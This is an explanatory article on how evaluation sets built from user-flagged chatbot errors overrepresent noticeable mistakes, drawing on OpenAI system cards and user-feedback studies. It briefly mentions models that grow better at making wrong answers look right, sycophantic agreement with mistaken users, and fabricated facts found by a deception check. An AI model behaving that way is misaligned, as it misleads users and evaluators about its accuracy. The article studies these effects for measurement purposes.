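# Selection effects when user-flagged failures become an AI evaluation set

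## What a user-flagged evaluation set is

A user-flagged evaluation set is a collection of test prompts taken from real conversations in which users told the developer that an earlier AI model had got something wrong. The developer gives the same prompts to a newer model, counts the errors in its answers, and compares the result with an older model's. OpenAI reported results from such a set in several 2026 system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to describe how it tested the model, mostly for safety and reliability. OpenAI's set tests for factual errors, usually called hallucinations, in which a model states something false as if it were true.

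Users can only complain about errors they notice. Somebody who asks a chatbot when a treaty took effect usually doesn't know the answer, so they won't notice a plausible wrong date, and their question won't become a test prompt. A flagged set may still measure more than the errors people catch, depending on how the developer scores the answers.

### How OpenAI's version works

The fullest description is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). First, a ChatGPT user flags an answer as containing a factual error. OpenAI then de-identifies the conversation, removing details that could reveal who the user is. A newer model answers the same prompt, and a grading model (a second language model with web access) checks the new answer for factual errors.

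A *user flag* is a user's explicit sign that an answer was wrong, such as a thumbs-down, a report or a typed correction. A *flagged set* is an evaluation set whose prompts the developer chose because users flagged an earlier model's answers to them. That earlier model is the *source model*. OpenAI's set has several source models, since it draws on complaints about "prior models". The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether a new answer contains an error.

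OpenAI writes that users "specifically flagged" these conversations as containing factual errors, which sounds like more than a bare thumbs-down. OpenAI doesn't say which button or form they used, or whether anyone confirms that the user was right before the conversation goes into the set.

OpenAI measures both the *claim-level error rate*, the share of individual factual claims that are false, and the *response-level error rate*, the share of answers with at least one false claim. The response-level rate also depends on how many claims each answer contains, which varies between models. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the rest. An answer with ten claims then has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty claims has about a 33% chance, even though the claim-level error rate is the same. A newer model that makes more claims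 per answer can therefore have a much lower claim-level error rate than its predecessor but nearly the same response-level rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains such a discrepancy this way.

### The 2026 system cards

The flagged set is the only test under the hallucinations heading in the April GPT-5.5 card. The May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, an everyday chat model that reasons only briefly before answering, includes the flagged set and two other prompt sets. One, which OpenAI calls its primary set, contains prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. The other contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

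The July launch card for GPT-5.6 returned to using the flagged set alone and added a measure of whether the model reproduced the specific error that the user had flagged, alongside the existing measure of whether the new answer contained any error. An August update for the versions of GPT-5.6 that ChatGPT uses, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), again used all three prompt sets and the web-connected grader, but not the new measure. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the flagged set alone, with both of July's measures. Two October cards for other models in the family, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also list performance on user-flagged cases as the only item under hallucinations.

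The May and August cards, both for ChatGPT's everyday models, have three prompt sets and the other cards have one, so the Astra card does not mark the point when OpenAI dropped its other factuality tests. With three sets, a reader can at least check whether progress on flagged prompts came with progress on prompts included without a complaint. OpenAI reported improvement on all three sets both times. The Astra card reports that the new model makes fewer errors than its predecessor, but its single set doesn't allow that comparison.

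This figure is easy to confuse with another hallucination figure for Astra that drew press attention. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune magazine, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, that the post had for a while shown 2% and 9.4% instead. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, objected that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

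That benchmark is probably separate from the flagged set. It appears in the post's table of alignment results, and the threefold drop matches a statement elsewhere in the post that Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor to misdescribe its own capabilities and affordances (roughly, what it can do and what tools it has). But the objection also applies to the flagged set, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or describe the grader in the section on user-flagged cases.

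### What OpenAI warns about, and why it builds the set anyway

OpenAI does not present the flagged set as a measure of how often ChatGPT is wrong. The GPT-5.5 card describes the conversations as "especially hallucination-prone cases, not a representative slice of all production traffic", meaning all real use of the deployed product. The GPT-5.5 Instant card adds that the values do not reflect how common errors are in production. The strongest wording is in the Astra card, where OpenAI expects error rates on the set to be "much higher than the true error rates in production".

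These warnings are fair, but the only consequence they spell out concerns the level of the number. Someone who takes them on board could still come away thinking that ordinary ChatGPT answers contain the same errors, just fewer of them. The mix can be off too, with too many errors of the sort that people catch and too few of the sort that slide by. ("Not a representative slice" covers this, if one reads it generously.)

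The case for having such a set is still pretty good. OpenAI's stated purpose is to focus on errors that harm the user experience, and a flag is decent evidence that an answer bothered somebody. The set also has a statistical advantage. If one answer in a hundred contains an error, grading a thousand random answers turns up about ten errors, too few to tell two decent models apart. If the older model fails on 40% of the prompts in a flagged set, grading a thousand of its answers to those prompts turns up four hundred. OpenAI similarly says that it chose hard prompts to get "a sensitive research signal over time". Users also find the errors for free, whereas the alternative is paying to check thousands of correct answers to find a few wrong ones.

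Developers can also get hard prompts by deciding in advance what kind of failure to look for. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes several such tests. One uses questions that rest on false premises. Another, the MASK benchmark, pressures a model to assert things it believes to be false. Others check whether the model invents the content of a missing input or claims to have tools it wasn't given. User complaints have an advantage over these tests because they can bring in failures that no researcher thought of.

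### Choosing the prompts and judging the answers

Selection can enter a flagged set both when the developer decides which prompts to include and when the grader decides whether a new answer passes. People tend to treat these as the same step.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a composer, sees that the birthplace is wrong, and flags the answer. The birthplace is a *noticed error*, one that the user recognised as an error. A newer model then gets the same prompt and writes its own biography, with perhaps fifteen factual claims. Under OpenAI's main measure, a grader looks for any factual error among the fifteen. If the new answer gets the birthplace right but the year of a premiere wrong, it counts as an answer with an error, even though this user might never have caught the year. The measure can therefore count *unnoticed errors*, which are errors that the user does not recognise.

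Users choose the prompts, but the grader judges the new answers, so the resulting error rate can include many mistakes that no user would have noticed. However, the grader only checks answers to prompts from conversations where somebody noticed a problem. If the model is wrong about whole topics and nobody ever catches it, those topics stay out of the set, however good the grader is.

(The grader has blind spots of its own. The web can settle a composer's birthplace. It is much less help with the holiday policy of the user's employer, which the user may know by heart.)

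In the measure that OpenAI introduced in July, by contrast, the user's complaint determines both which prompt is included and what counts as failing it. The new biography passes if it doesn't repeat the wrong birthplace, whatever it says about the premiere. This is a sensible way to find out whether a known fault has gone away, but it doesn't check the other fourteen claims. It also depends more heavily on the user being right. If the composer really was born in the town that the source model named, a new model that names the same town could fail for a correct answer, unless OpenAI screens out mistaken complaints. The two measures can give different results. In the July card, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

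### Errors that never reach the set

An error has to get past two hurdles to become a user flag. Someone must recognise it, and then that person must bother to say so. The *notice rate* is the share of errors of a given kind that users recognise. The *report rate* is the share of noticed errors that users flag. For any kind of error,

flags = errors × notice rate × report rate.

Suppose that in one month a model gives users 1,000 dead links and 1,000 wrong historical dates. Users recognise half of the dead links, because nothing loads when they click, but only 2% of the wrong dates. They flag a tenth of the errors they recognise. The developer therefore receives 50 flags about links and 2 about dates, so dead links look 25 times as common as wrong dates even though the model produced equal numbers of each.

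Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value goes unrecorded depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. If a man on a diet weighs himself only on mornings when he feels light, his recorded average will be lower than his real average, and another year of such mornings won't fix it. Days missed because the scale's battery died, by contrast, would do little harm. User flags have the dieter's problem, because whether an error reaches the developer depends on how visible it is. Ten times as many flags would mostly add more errors in the same mix.

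The direct remedy is an *audit sample*, a set of answers that the developer draws at random from all traffic and checks regardless of whether anyone complained. OpenAI already does something close to this for content that breaks its rules. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. A flagged set cannot provide such an estimate for traffic as a whole. However, OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

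OpenAI also looked for deceptive behaviour on representative prompts, and one of its categories was fabricated facts. This category is narrower than factual error, but it is the closest thing in the card to an audit of factuality. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification process was producing false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. Flagged conversations are also de-identified, so the same problem could in principle affect them.

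The remaining term is *carry-over*, the extent to which unnoticed errors fall along with errors on the flagged set. Carry-over could be high if the two kinds of error share a cause. For example, if a model gets both birthplaces and premiere dates wrong because it has learned obscure facts poorly, whatever fixes one should help with the other. Carry-over could be close to zero, or even negative, if a newer model has mainly become better at making its wrong answers look right.

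## How an error becomes a test case

An error becomes a test case only if a user reads the answer, notices the error and flags it, and a *curator*, the person or program that picks conversations for the set, then keeps it. Errors drop out at every step, and the mix of errors changes whenever some kinds drop out at a higher rate than others.

Sociologists of law studied a similar chain when they asked why so few injuries lead to legal disputes. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided it into naming (realising that one has been harmed), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). They wrote that most cases drop out early and that naming may be the critical step, because disputes may depend more on what people perceive as an injury than on their later decisions. A developer who relies on user flags is in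 roughly the same position as a court, which hears only the cases people bring.

### How the steps change the mix

The *keep rate* is the share of flags of a given kind that the curator puts into the set. (Reading doesn't get a rate of its own here. If the user skips the paragraph with the error in it, that counts as not noticing.) For errors of type k,

share of the set = (errors of type k × notice rate × report rate × keep rate) ÷ (the same product, summed over all types),

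where each type has its own three rates. This is the mix of errors that brought prompts into the set, not of those that the grader later finds.

Suppose a model gives one million answers, and 50,000 of them contain one error each. Of these errors, 10,000 are noticeable, like code that won't run, and 40,000 are hidden, like a plausible wrong date in a stranger's biography. Users recognise 60% of the noticeable errors and 5% of the hidden ones. They report 5% of the errors they recognise of each kind, and the curator keeps every flag.

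- Noticeable errors: 10,000 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 300 flags
- Hidden errors: 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 100 flags

Hidden errors are 80% of all the errors but only 25% of the set.

In this example, users recognise 8,000 errors, of which 2,000 are hidden, so the hidden share has already fallen to 25% before anyone reports any errors. Users then fail to report 7,600 of the 8,000, but the share stays at 25% because they report both kinds equally often.

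The table changes one rate at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change | Noticeable errors in the set | Hidden errors in the set | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Users recognise 60% of hidden errors | 300 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Users recognise 1% of hidden errors | 300 | 20 | 6% |
| Users report 10% of both kinds | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| Users report 2.5% of the hidden errors they recognise | 300 | 50 | 14% |
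| The curator keeps half of the flags on hidden errors | 300 | 50 | 14% |

The last row is plausible. A curator can confirm in seconds that a link is dead, but may need a lawyer to confirm that an answer misread a statute, and so may drop the flag about the statute.

A gap between the rates for hidden and noticeable errors has the same effect on the set whether it occurs in noticing, reporting or keeping, because the rates are multiplied together. There are four hidden errors for every noticeable one, but users notice 5% of the hidden errors and 60% of the noticeable ones. This twelvefold gap leaves the set with one hidden error for every three noticeable ones. The step that distorts the set most is therefore the one where the rates for the two kinds differ by the largest factor. That step is probably noticing, since notice rates can range from nearly 100% for a crash down to zero.

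The gap in reporting is probably smaller, if people treat chatbots anything like they treat shops. *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, by Best and Andreasen, draws on telephone interviews with 2,419 people in 34 US cities in 1975. It separates manifest problems, such as breakage or a missing delivery, from problems that take some judgement, such as poor design. When people had rated a purchase as unsatisfactory, they had complained about 66% of the manifest problems and 42% of the judgemental ones. For problems they mentioned only after a follow-up question, the figures were 52% and 24%, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1.

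With equal notice rates, that larger gap lowers the hidden share in the example from 80% to 64%. The assumed gap in notice rates alone lowers it to 25%, and both gaps together lower it to 13%. The two gaps may well occur together, because an error that is hard to spot is often also hard to complain about.

Some evidence suggests that the gap can be much larger for AI systems. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite deployed language models where some topics drew 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others, relative to traffic. That range doesn't show which step is responsible, because a topic can draw more feedback if the model does worse on it, if users notice more errors, or if they care more about them.

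### What makes users notice an error

A pharmacist would easily spot a wrong dose that most patients would miss. The rate at which people notice a kind of error is therefore an average that depends on who receives it.

A similar pattern appears among shoppers. In Best and Andreasen's survey, the households with the lowest income, education and occupational prestige reported problems (other than price) with 15.8% of their purchases, compared with 21.6% for the highest group. Best and Andreasen thought that poorer households, rather than buying better goods, were more likely to expect shoddiness and not count it as a defect, or to feel powerless to protest. If chatbot users are similar, a flagged set will overrepresent the errors that a model makes with expert users.

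Users can notice some errors without expertise, such as when code crashes or a chatbot gets their birthday wrong, because they already have a reliable way to check. Most answers come with no such check, so users judge them by whether they look right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study with a small, specialised group of participants, concluded that whether an error goes unnoticed depends partly on the reader's rules of thumb.

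Users also skim. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they use chatbots and what stops them from giving feedback. One looked at the high-level structure and described the rest as "more of a gut check". Another admitted to copying and pasting answers without thinking about feedback when time was short. Someone reading this way would notice a missing section more easily than a wrong figure within one.

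Users are less likely to report an error when its harm is delayed. Bad advice about a tax deduction might do no visible harm until a letter arrives a year later, and by then the user may have forgotten where the advice came from. Felstiner and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became the basis of compensation claims only once they stopped seeing this as normal.

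Noticing the harm isn't quite enough either, which is where blaming comes in. When a program fails, the user may suspect the chatbot's code, or an old library, or their own typing. Only the first of these counts as a noticed error. (Shoppers have this trouble too. In Best and Andreasen's survey, one household complained that clothes fell apart after a wear or two, and the shop replied that the kids could have ripped them.)

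### Why users don't report what they notice

Explaining what went wrong takes longer than pressing a thumbs-down button, and some of the people whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed found it hard to put into words. Most of the five inexperienced users didn't know that they could give feedback. The experienced users knew, but they often rephrased the question, started a new chat, tried another chatbot or fixed the answer by hand instead. Expertise may therefore both increase and reduce reporting, because experts notice more errors but are also the most able to fix them without reporting them.

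The number of flags a developer collects depends heavily on what counts as a flag. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for software developers over nine weeks, and they pressed a thumbs button on 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Feedback typed into the chat is far more common. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found some in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since the second excludes conversations where the user wrote only once. But the difference makes sense, because a typed correction might get the user a better answer straight away, while a thumbs-down mostly helps the developer.

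Typed corrections have their own gap, because they only come from people who stay in the conversation. Many people just leave. In Best and Andreasen's survey, people did nothing about 60% of the problems they perceived and complained to the seller about 31%. In another 6% of cases, their only response was to change brand, seller or buying habits. With cosmetics, people who did anything at all were about as likely to walk away as to complain, while with home repairs about nine in ten complained. (Marketing textbooks paint a bleaker picture. O'Reilly's *Dealing with Customer Complaints*, a textbook extract, puts the share of dissatisfied customers who complain at about 5%.)

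A chatbot is closer to the cosmetics than to the home repairs, because trying another one is easy. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the failures, 79% drew no overt reaction from the user, and the most common pattern was "the walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation. In 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message, and the records don't show whether a user who left had got what they needed or given up.

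Users who leave without reporting an error shrink the set, but they distort its mix of errors only if some kinds of error drive more people away than others, which is probably the case. If an error ruins someone's first session, the developer may lose all of that person's later conversations and flags. *Eval Selection Bias*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that the distortion compounds, because each refresh of a test set draws on users who have already put up with the product's faults. The post offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. It would change the first term of the formula as well as the report rate, because the model stops making errors on a certain kind of question once the people who asked it have left.

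How strongly people feel also affects which errors they flag. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude models, warned that the ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad interactions. A user who spots a small slip in an otherwise useful answer has little reason to flag it.

### When nobody notices

The model in the example could also make a third type of error, one that users never recognise, such as inventing a clause in a contract that the user will never open. If it makes 20,000 of these, they are 29% of all its errors, but they add 20,000 × 0 × 0.05 = 0 errors to the set. The set still has 300 noticeable errors and 100 hidden ones.

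More traffic doesn't help when users never notice a type of error. With ten million answers instead of one million, the developer gets 3,000 noticeable errors and 1,000 hidden ones, but still none of the third type, although the model has made 200,000 of them. A very low notice rate is a milder problem. If users recognised one in a thousand of these errors, the developer could expect one flag from the first million answers and ten from ten million. These errors would still be a tiny share of the set, but someone reading the flags could learn that they happen.

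A curator who knew the notice rates could undo the distortion between the two original types, though those rates are hard to learn. Keeping every hidden error and one in twelve of the noticeable ones would leave 100 hidden errors and 25 noticeable ones, which returns the hidden share to 80%. No keep rate can restore a type with no flags.

Best and Andreasen had the same problem. They left out defects that buyers could hardly ever discern, such as poor crash protection in cars, harmful substances in food and drugs, and unnecessary surgery. These examples show that some of the worst errors can be impossible to notice.

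### When users flag correct answers

Users also flag correct answers, because they dislike them or are mistaken, which the example has so far ignored. It has 950,000 correct answers, so even a tiny rate of wrong flags matters. If users flag one correct answer in 10,000, they add 95 wrong flags to the 400 right ones. If they flag one in 1,000, they add 950. In that case, unless the curator checks the flags, 70% of the set consists of prompts that the source model answered correctly, and the hidden errors' share drops from 25% to 7%.

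Users of an older chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3, both flagged good messages and missed bad ones. The chatbot went online in 2022 with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, asked crowdworkers to judge samples of its messages. The crowdworkers rated many of the disliked messages as good, from 38% of those that users had called off topic to 71% of those disliked for "other" reasons. They also rated 17.5% of the messages without feedback as bad. Applied to all the messages, these rates imply that about half of the 56,000 disliked messages were bad, and that users gave no feedback on roughly 460,000 other bad ones. However, "good" in a casual chat is a matter of taste, and some of the disagreement may be the crowdworkers' fault, so a set restricted to factual errors could have fewer wrong flags.

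Even reports about matters of fact can be unreliable, as social networks have learned from letting users report false news. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) acknowledges that people might mark a post as false because they disagree with it or dislike whoever posted it. Some reports have little to do with falsehood. Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, reviewed 8,975 items that Facebook and Instagram users had reported as false news. In the French Instagram sample, 58% were scams, spam, or fake offers and announcements.

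In *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging*, Coscia and Rossi (2020) looked at the ten most-flagged domains among widely shared Italian links on Facebook. One was satirical. The other nine were major newspapers or news sites, and fact-checkers had judged their reported news to be true. They explain this with a simulation in which users flag an item if it seems too false or too far from their own politics. Popular, moderate and mostly accurate outlets get the most flags because they reach the most people, including those at the extremes. Dubious partisan stories circulate mostly among people who like them and don't flag them.

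The same habit could distort a flagged set in two ways. Users may flag a correct answer because it contradicts a firm belief, and they are unlikely to flag a wrong answer that agrees with them. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed had noticed an AI agreeing when the user was wrong, but most such errors would probably go unremarked because the user believes the same thing.

Checking the flags solves only part of this problem. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact Checking Program Birdwatch* describes research on volunteers who flagged misleading tweets, and who flagged the other party's tweets more readily than their own side's. Professional fact-checkers agreed with the volunteers on 86% of 57 tweets that the volunteers had judged misleading. The sample is small, but it shows how flags can be mostly right and still one-sided. A curator can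 remove the wrong flags but can't add the errors that users didn't flag because they liked the answer.

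## Which AI errors users notice and report

When a user misses an error, the logs contain the error but no sign that anything went wrong. Researchers can therefore estimate how often users notice errors only if someone other than the user knows which answers were bad. Some researchers search real conversations for failures and check whether the user reacted. Others deliberately give people wrong answers and see who objects. Logs come from real use, but they don't show what a silent user was thinking. Experimenters can ask participants what they were thinking, but participants have less at stake in the answer than real users do.

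### Failures that draw no reaction

Potts and Sudhof searched WildChat, a set of de-identified conversations that users let researchers publish in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They call a failure invisible if the user gave no overt sign that something had gone wrong.

The first version of the study used 168,563 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, excluding jailbreak attempts, explicit material and prompts that ChatGPT refused straight away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged each conversation from a list of 28 labels, such as "goal failure" or "explicit user dissatisfaction". A conversation counted as a failure if it had the goal-failure tag, and the failure counted as visible if the conversation also had a tag for an overt reaction. ChatGPT failed in 29,640 conversations (18%), and 78% of those failures were invisible.

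The later version covered 100,000 conversations. Several models tagged each conversation, and a final model classified 79% of the failures as invisible, 12% as visible and 9% as mixed (the user caught some problems and missed others).

Taken at face value, the labels in the first version show that users noticed at least 22% of the failures. The true figure could be anywhere above that, because a user who spots a wrong answer and closes the tab leaves the same record as one who believes it. Users who wrote only one message also had no chance to react within the conversation. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 55% in the first version and 50% in the later one.

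Many of the failures aren't false statements. In the first version, the most common invisible type was "the drift", where ChatGPT pursues a goal related to the user's but not the same. The second was "the confidence trap", where it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Each was more common than all the visible failures combined. The third was "the mystery failure", where the user didn't get what they wanted and no other tag explained why. The remaining types include plausible answers to a question the user didn't ask, repetitive loops and unacknowledged contradictions. The confidence trap is closest to what a flagged set of factual errors is meant to capture, so the overall 78% is a poor guide to how often users miss a false claim.

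The ranking of types also depends heavily on how failures are labelled. The walkaway was the most common type in the later version but made up only 5.9% of failures in the first. Annotators who saw only the transcript agreed 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway, barely better than chance, and 75% of the time on whether a failure was invisible.

The human checks were fairly light for a dataset this size. Potts and Sudhof tuned the first labeller against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand, then each read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis and judged the labels to be high quality. But reading alongside the analysis is a better way to catch the model's false alarms than to find the failures it missed. A labeller can recognise a false claim only if it has the relevant knowledge, and Potts and Sudhof also tuned theirs to leave out doubtful cases. They reran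 the labelling on 2,000 conversations with two other models and got similar results, though different models may well miss the same failures.

So the true invisible share could be higher than 78%, because the labeller overlooks subtle errors, while the share that users really didn't notice could be a good deal lower. (Both authors are affiliated with the company Bigspin AI, and they recommend their classification to developers who monitor AI products. That gives them some stake in invisible failures being common, which isn't a reason to dismiss the numbers.)

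The visible failures also differed in kind from the invisible ones, which matters more for a flagged set. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify about a thousand failures by whether each came mainly from a lack of knowledge or skill, or mainly from how ChatGPT handled the exchange, such as guessing when it should have asked. Lack of knowledge or skill was the main cause of 20% of the visible failures by this classification, compared with 1% to 5% for most of the invisible types. If that's right, user reactions over-represent the kind of failure that a more capable model is most likely to fix.

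Of the ten most common domains, only software development had a strikingly high rate of visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because code is easy to verify and the people asking about it are often experts who will challenge a wrong answer.

### Whose failures become visible

Skilled users react to more failures. In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled about 1,000 WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, 26,958 in total. A model rated how skilfully each user worked with the AI. For the main analysis, they removed two odd clusters, which left 20,969 conversations. One cluster came from people reusing a viral prompt for writing image descriptions, and the other apparently came from a bot in a gaming chat.

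The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least fluent users, the figures were 24% and 12%. The most fluent users therefore had a visible failure in about 38 of every 100 conversations, compared with about 3 for the least fluent.

Suppose the most fluent users account for 5% of conversations and the least fluent for the other 95%. The fluent users would then have 12% of all failures but 41% of the visible ones. A developer who builds a test set from visible failures would draw heavily on the problems of a small and unusual group.

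Fluent users also bring harder problems. On a five-point scale of task complexity, the most fluent users averaged 3.1 and the least fluent 1.5, which helps explain why fluent users had more failures. In a regression that accounted for complexity, conversation length and subject, fluent users still had more visible failures, but failures on complex tasks were less visible, other things being equal. The evaluation set may therefore contain too many complex tasks, because fluent users bring them, and still miss many of the errors on those users' hardest tasks.

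This comparison is partly circular because the model judged fluency from the same conversations, and its strongest single indicator of low fluency was passive acceptance of what the AI said. A message that corrects the AI therefore tends to both raise the user's fluency rating and make a failure visible. The regression doesn't remove this problem, so the gap between 59% and 12% probably overstates how much skill matters. Still, the test cases in a flagged set come from people who push back, whether or not they are better at using AI.

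Fluency with AI is also different from knowing the subject, which the study doesn't measure.

### When experimenters plant the errors

In an experiment, the researcher knows which answers are wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, which the participants didn't know. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

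| Theta's answer came with | Participants disagreed when it was wrong | Participants disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Participants disagreed with right answers (last column) about as often as with wrong ones (middle column), and more often when there were no sources. Much of their disagreement with wrong answers must therefore have been guesswork, so the 17% to 32% in the middle column is not the rate at which they noticed errors. If people flagged answers on this basis, a large share of the flags would be mistaken.

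Kim and colleagues deliberately used unusually hard questions. They wrote 32 from children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people without AI help, and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Random guessing would get half of them right, so many people must have started with a false belief that Theta's wrong answer then confirmed. One question asked whether the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young (echidnas lay eggs too). People often ask chatbots about things they know nothing about, and they may do somewhat better on those questions than on ones where they are confidently mistaken.

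Participants usually didn't disagree with a wrong answer, even when its explanation contradicted it. For example, one of Theta's answers put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants disagreed with 30% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent like this, compared with 17% of those whose explanations were consistent.

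When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. But 189 of the 308 never clicked one. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, and the clicking rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the main experiment. People may check more when they have to narrate what they're doing, so laboratory studies could easily overstate how often people notice errors in ordinary use.

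Users can notice some errors without outside knowledge. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people worked on everyday decisions with explicit requirements, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. Participants noticed the specific problem in 50% of the faulty answers, or 40% when the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions. When they noticed a problem, they named it in their next request 72% of the time.

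That 72% is a sort of report rate, and it's far higher than the rate for any feedback button. Users could get a better recommendation by naming the problem, and writing a request was part of the task.

Zheng and colleagues had originally considered planting factual errors as well. In a pilot with 21 people, they compared broken requirements with claims that contradicted a source the participant could open. Six people caught the broken requirement and one caught the factual error. The team then dropped factual errors from the main experiment, because so few people detected them that it would have been hard to measure any difference between conditions. The pilot is tiny, but it's the most direct comparison among these experiments, and it points the way one would expect. (It's also a small selection effect of its own. The published notice rate describes the errors that people were able to notice.)

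Both experiments suggest that a product's design can change how often users notice errors while the errors stay the same. Clarifying questions made people feel better understood, and they then spent less time reviewing the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer that had no sources cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. A developer who introduced either feature might see fewer complaints and conclude that the model had improved.

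Users can notice that an answer is wrong and still describe the error inaccurately. In *IntelliExplain* (2024), non-professional programmers using an ordinary chat model for SQL and Python tasks gave accurate feedback on its code only about 40% of the time. Inaccurate feedback might still lead the developer to a failed answer, but it would be a bad basis for testing whether a new model repeats the specific error the user described.

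Asking users how often they encounter errors doesn't solve the problem, because they can only report the errors they notice. In interviews and surveys for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Some of the 18% may also have encountered hallucinations without noticing.

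### What people complain about in chat

Most negative feedback in chat logs doesn't say that the answer was wrong. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, one of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a website where people try out and compare models. There were 101 pieces of feedback:

- 37 where the user repeated or rephrased the request
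- 24 where the user asked for clarification or for something missing
- 18 where the user said the answer was wrong and explained how
- 13 where the user said it was wrong without explaining
- 9 where the user praised the answer

Only 31 of these are user flags in the strict sense, and only 18 would show a developer what to look for. A user might rephrase a request because they spotted an error, or just because they thought they had asked badly.

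How common complaints seem depends on what researchers count as a complaint. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for dissatisfaction in 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one user message, and found it in 13,582, or 9%. Factual error was one of nine criteria for dissatisfaction, along with poor style, too little detail, ignored instructions and others. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a small hand-labelled sample and counted rephrasing and requests for clarification as feedback. It found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations.

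Counting feedback automatically adds uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback. The automatic method in *Naturally Occurring Feedback* found 58 of the 101 hand-labelled cases, but it also flagged 76 passages that the researchers hadn't counted as feedback.

Liu and colleagues also found that people were not mainly complaining about refusals. Refusals made up under 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. If most complaints had been about refusals, they would have been a poor way to find errors.

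Turning complaint counts into a notice rate also requires an independent count of the errors. A dataset from 2019 has both. In a sample of 100 chatbot conversations, annotators had marked 48 errors, while *Naturally Occurring Feedback* reports only 11 instances of negative feedback. Even if each instance was about a different error, users let 37 errors pass without comment.

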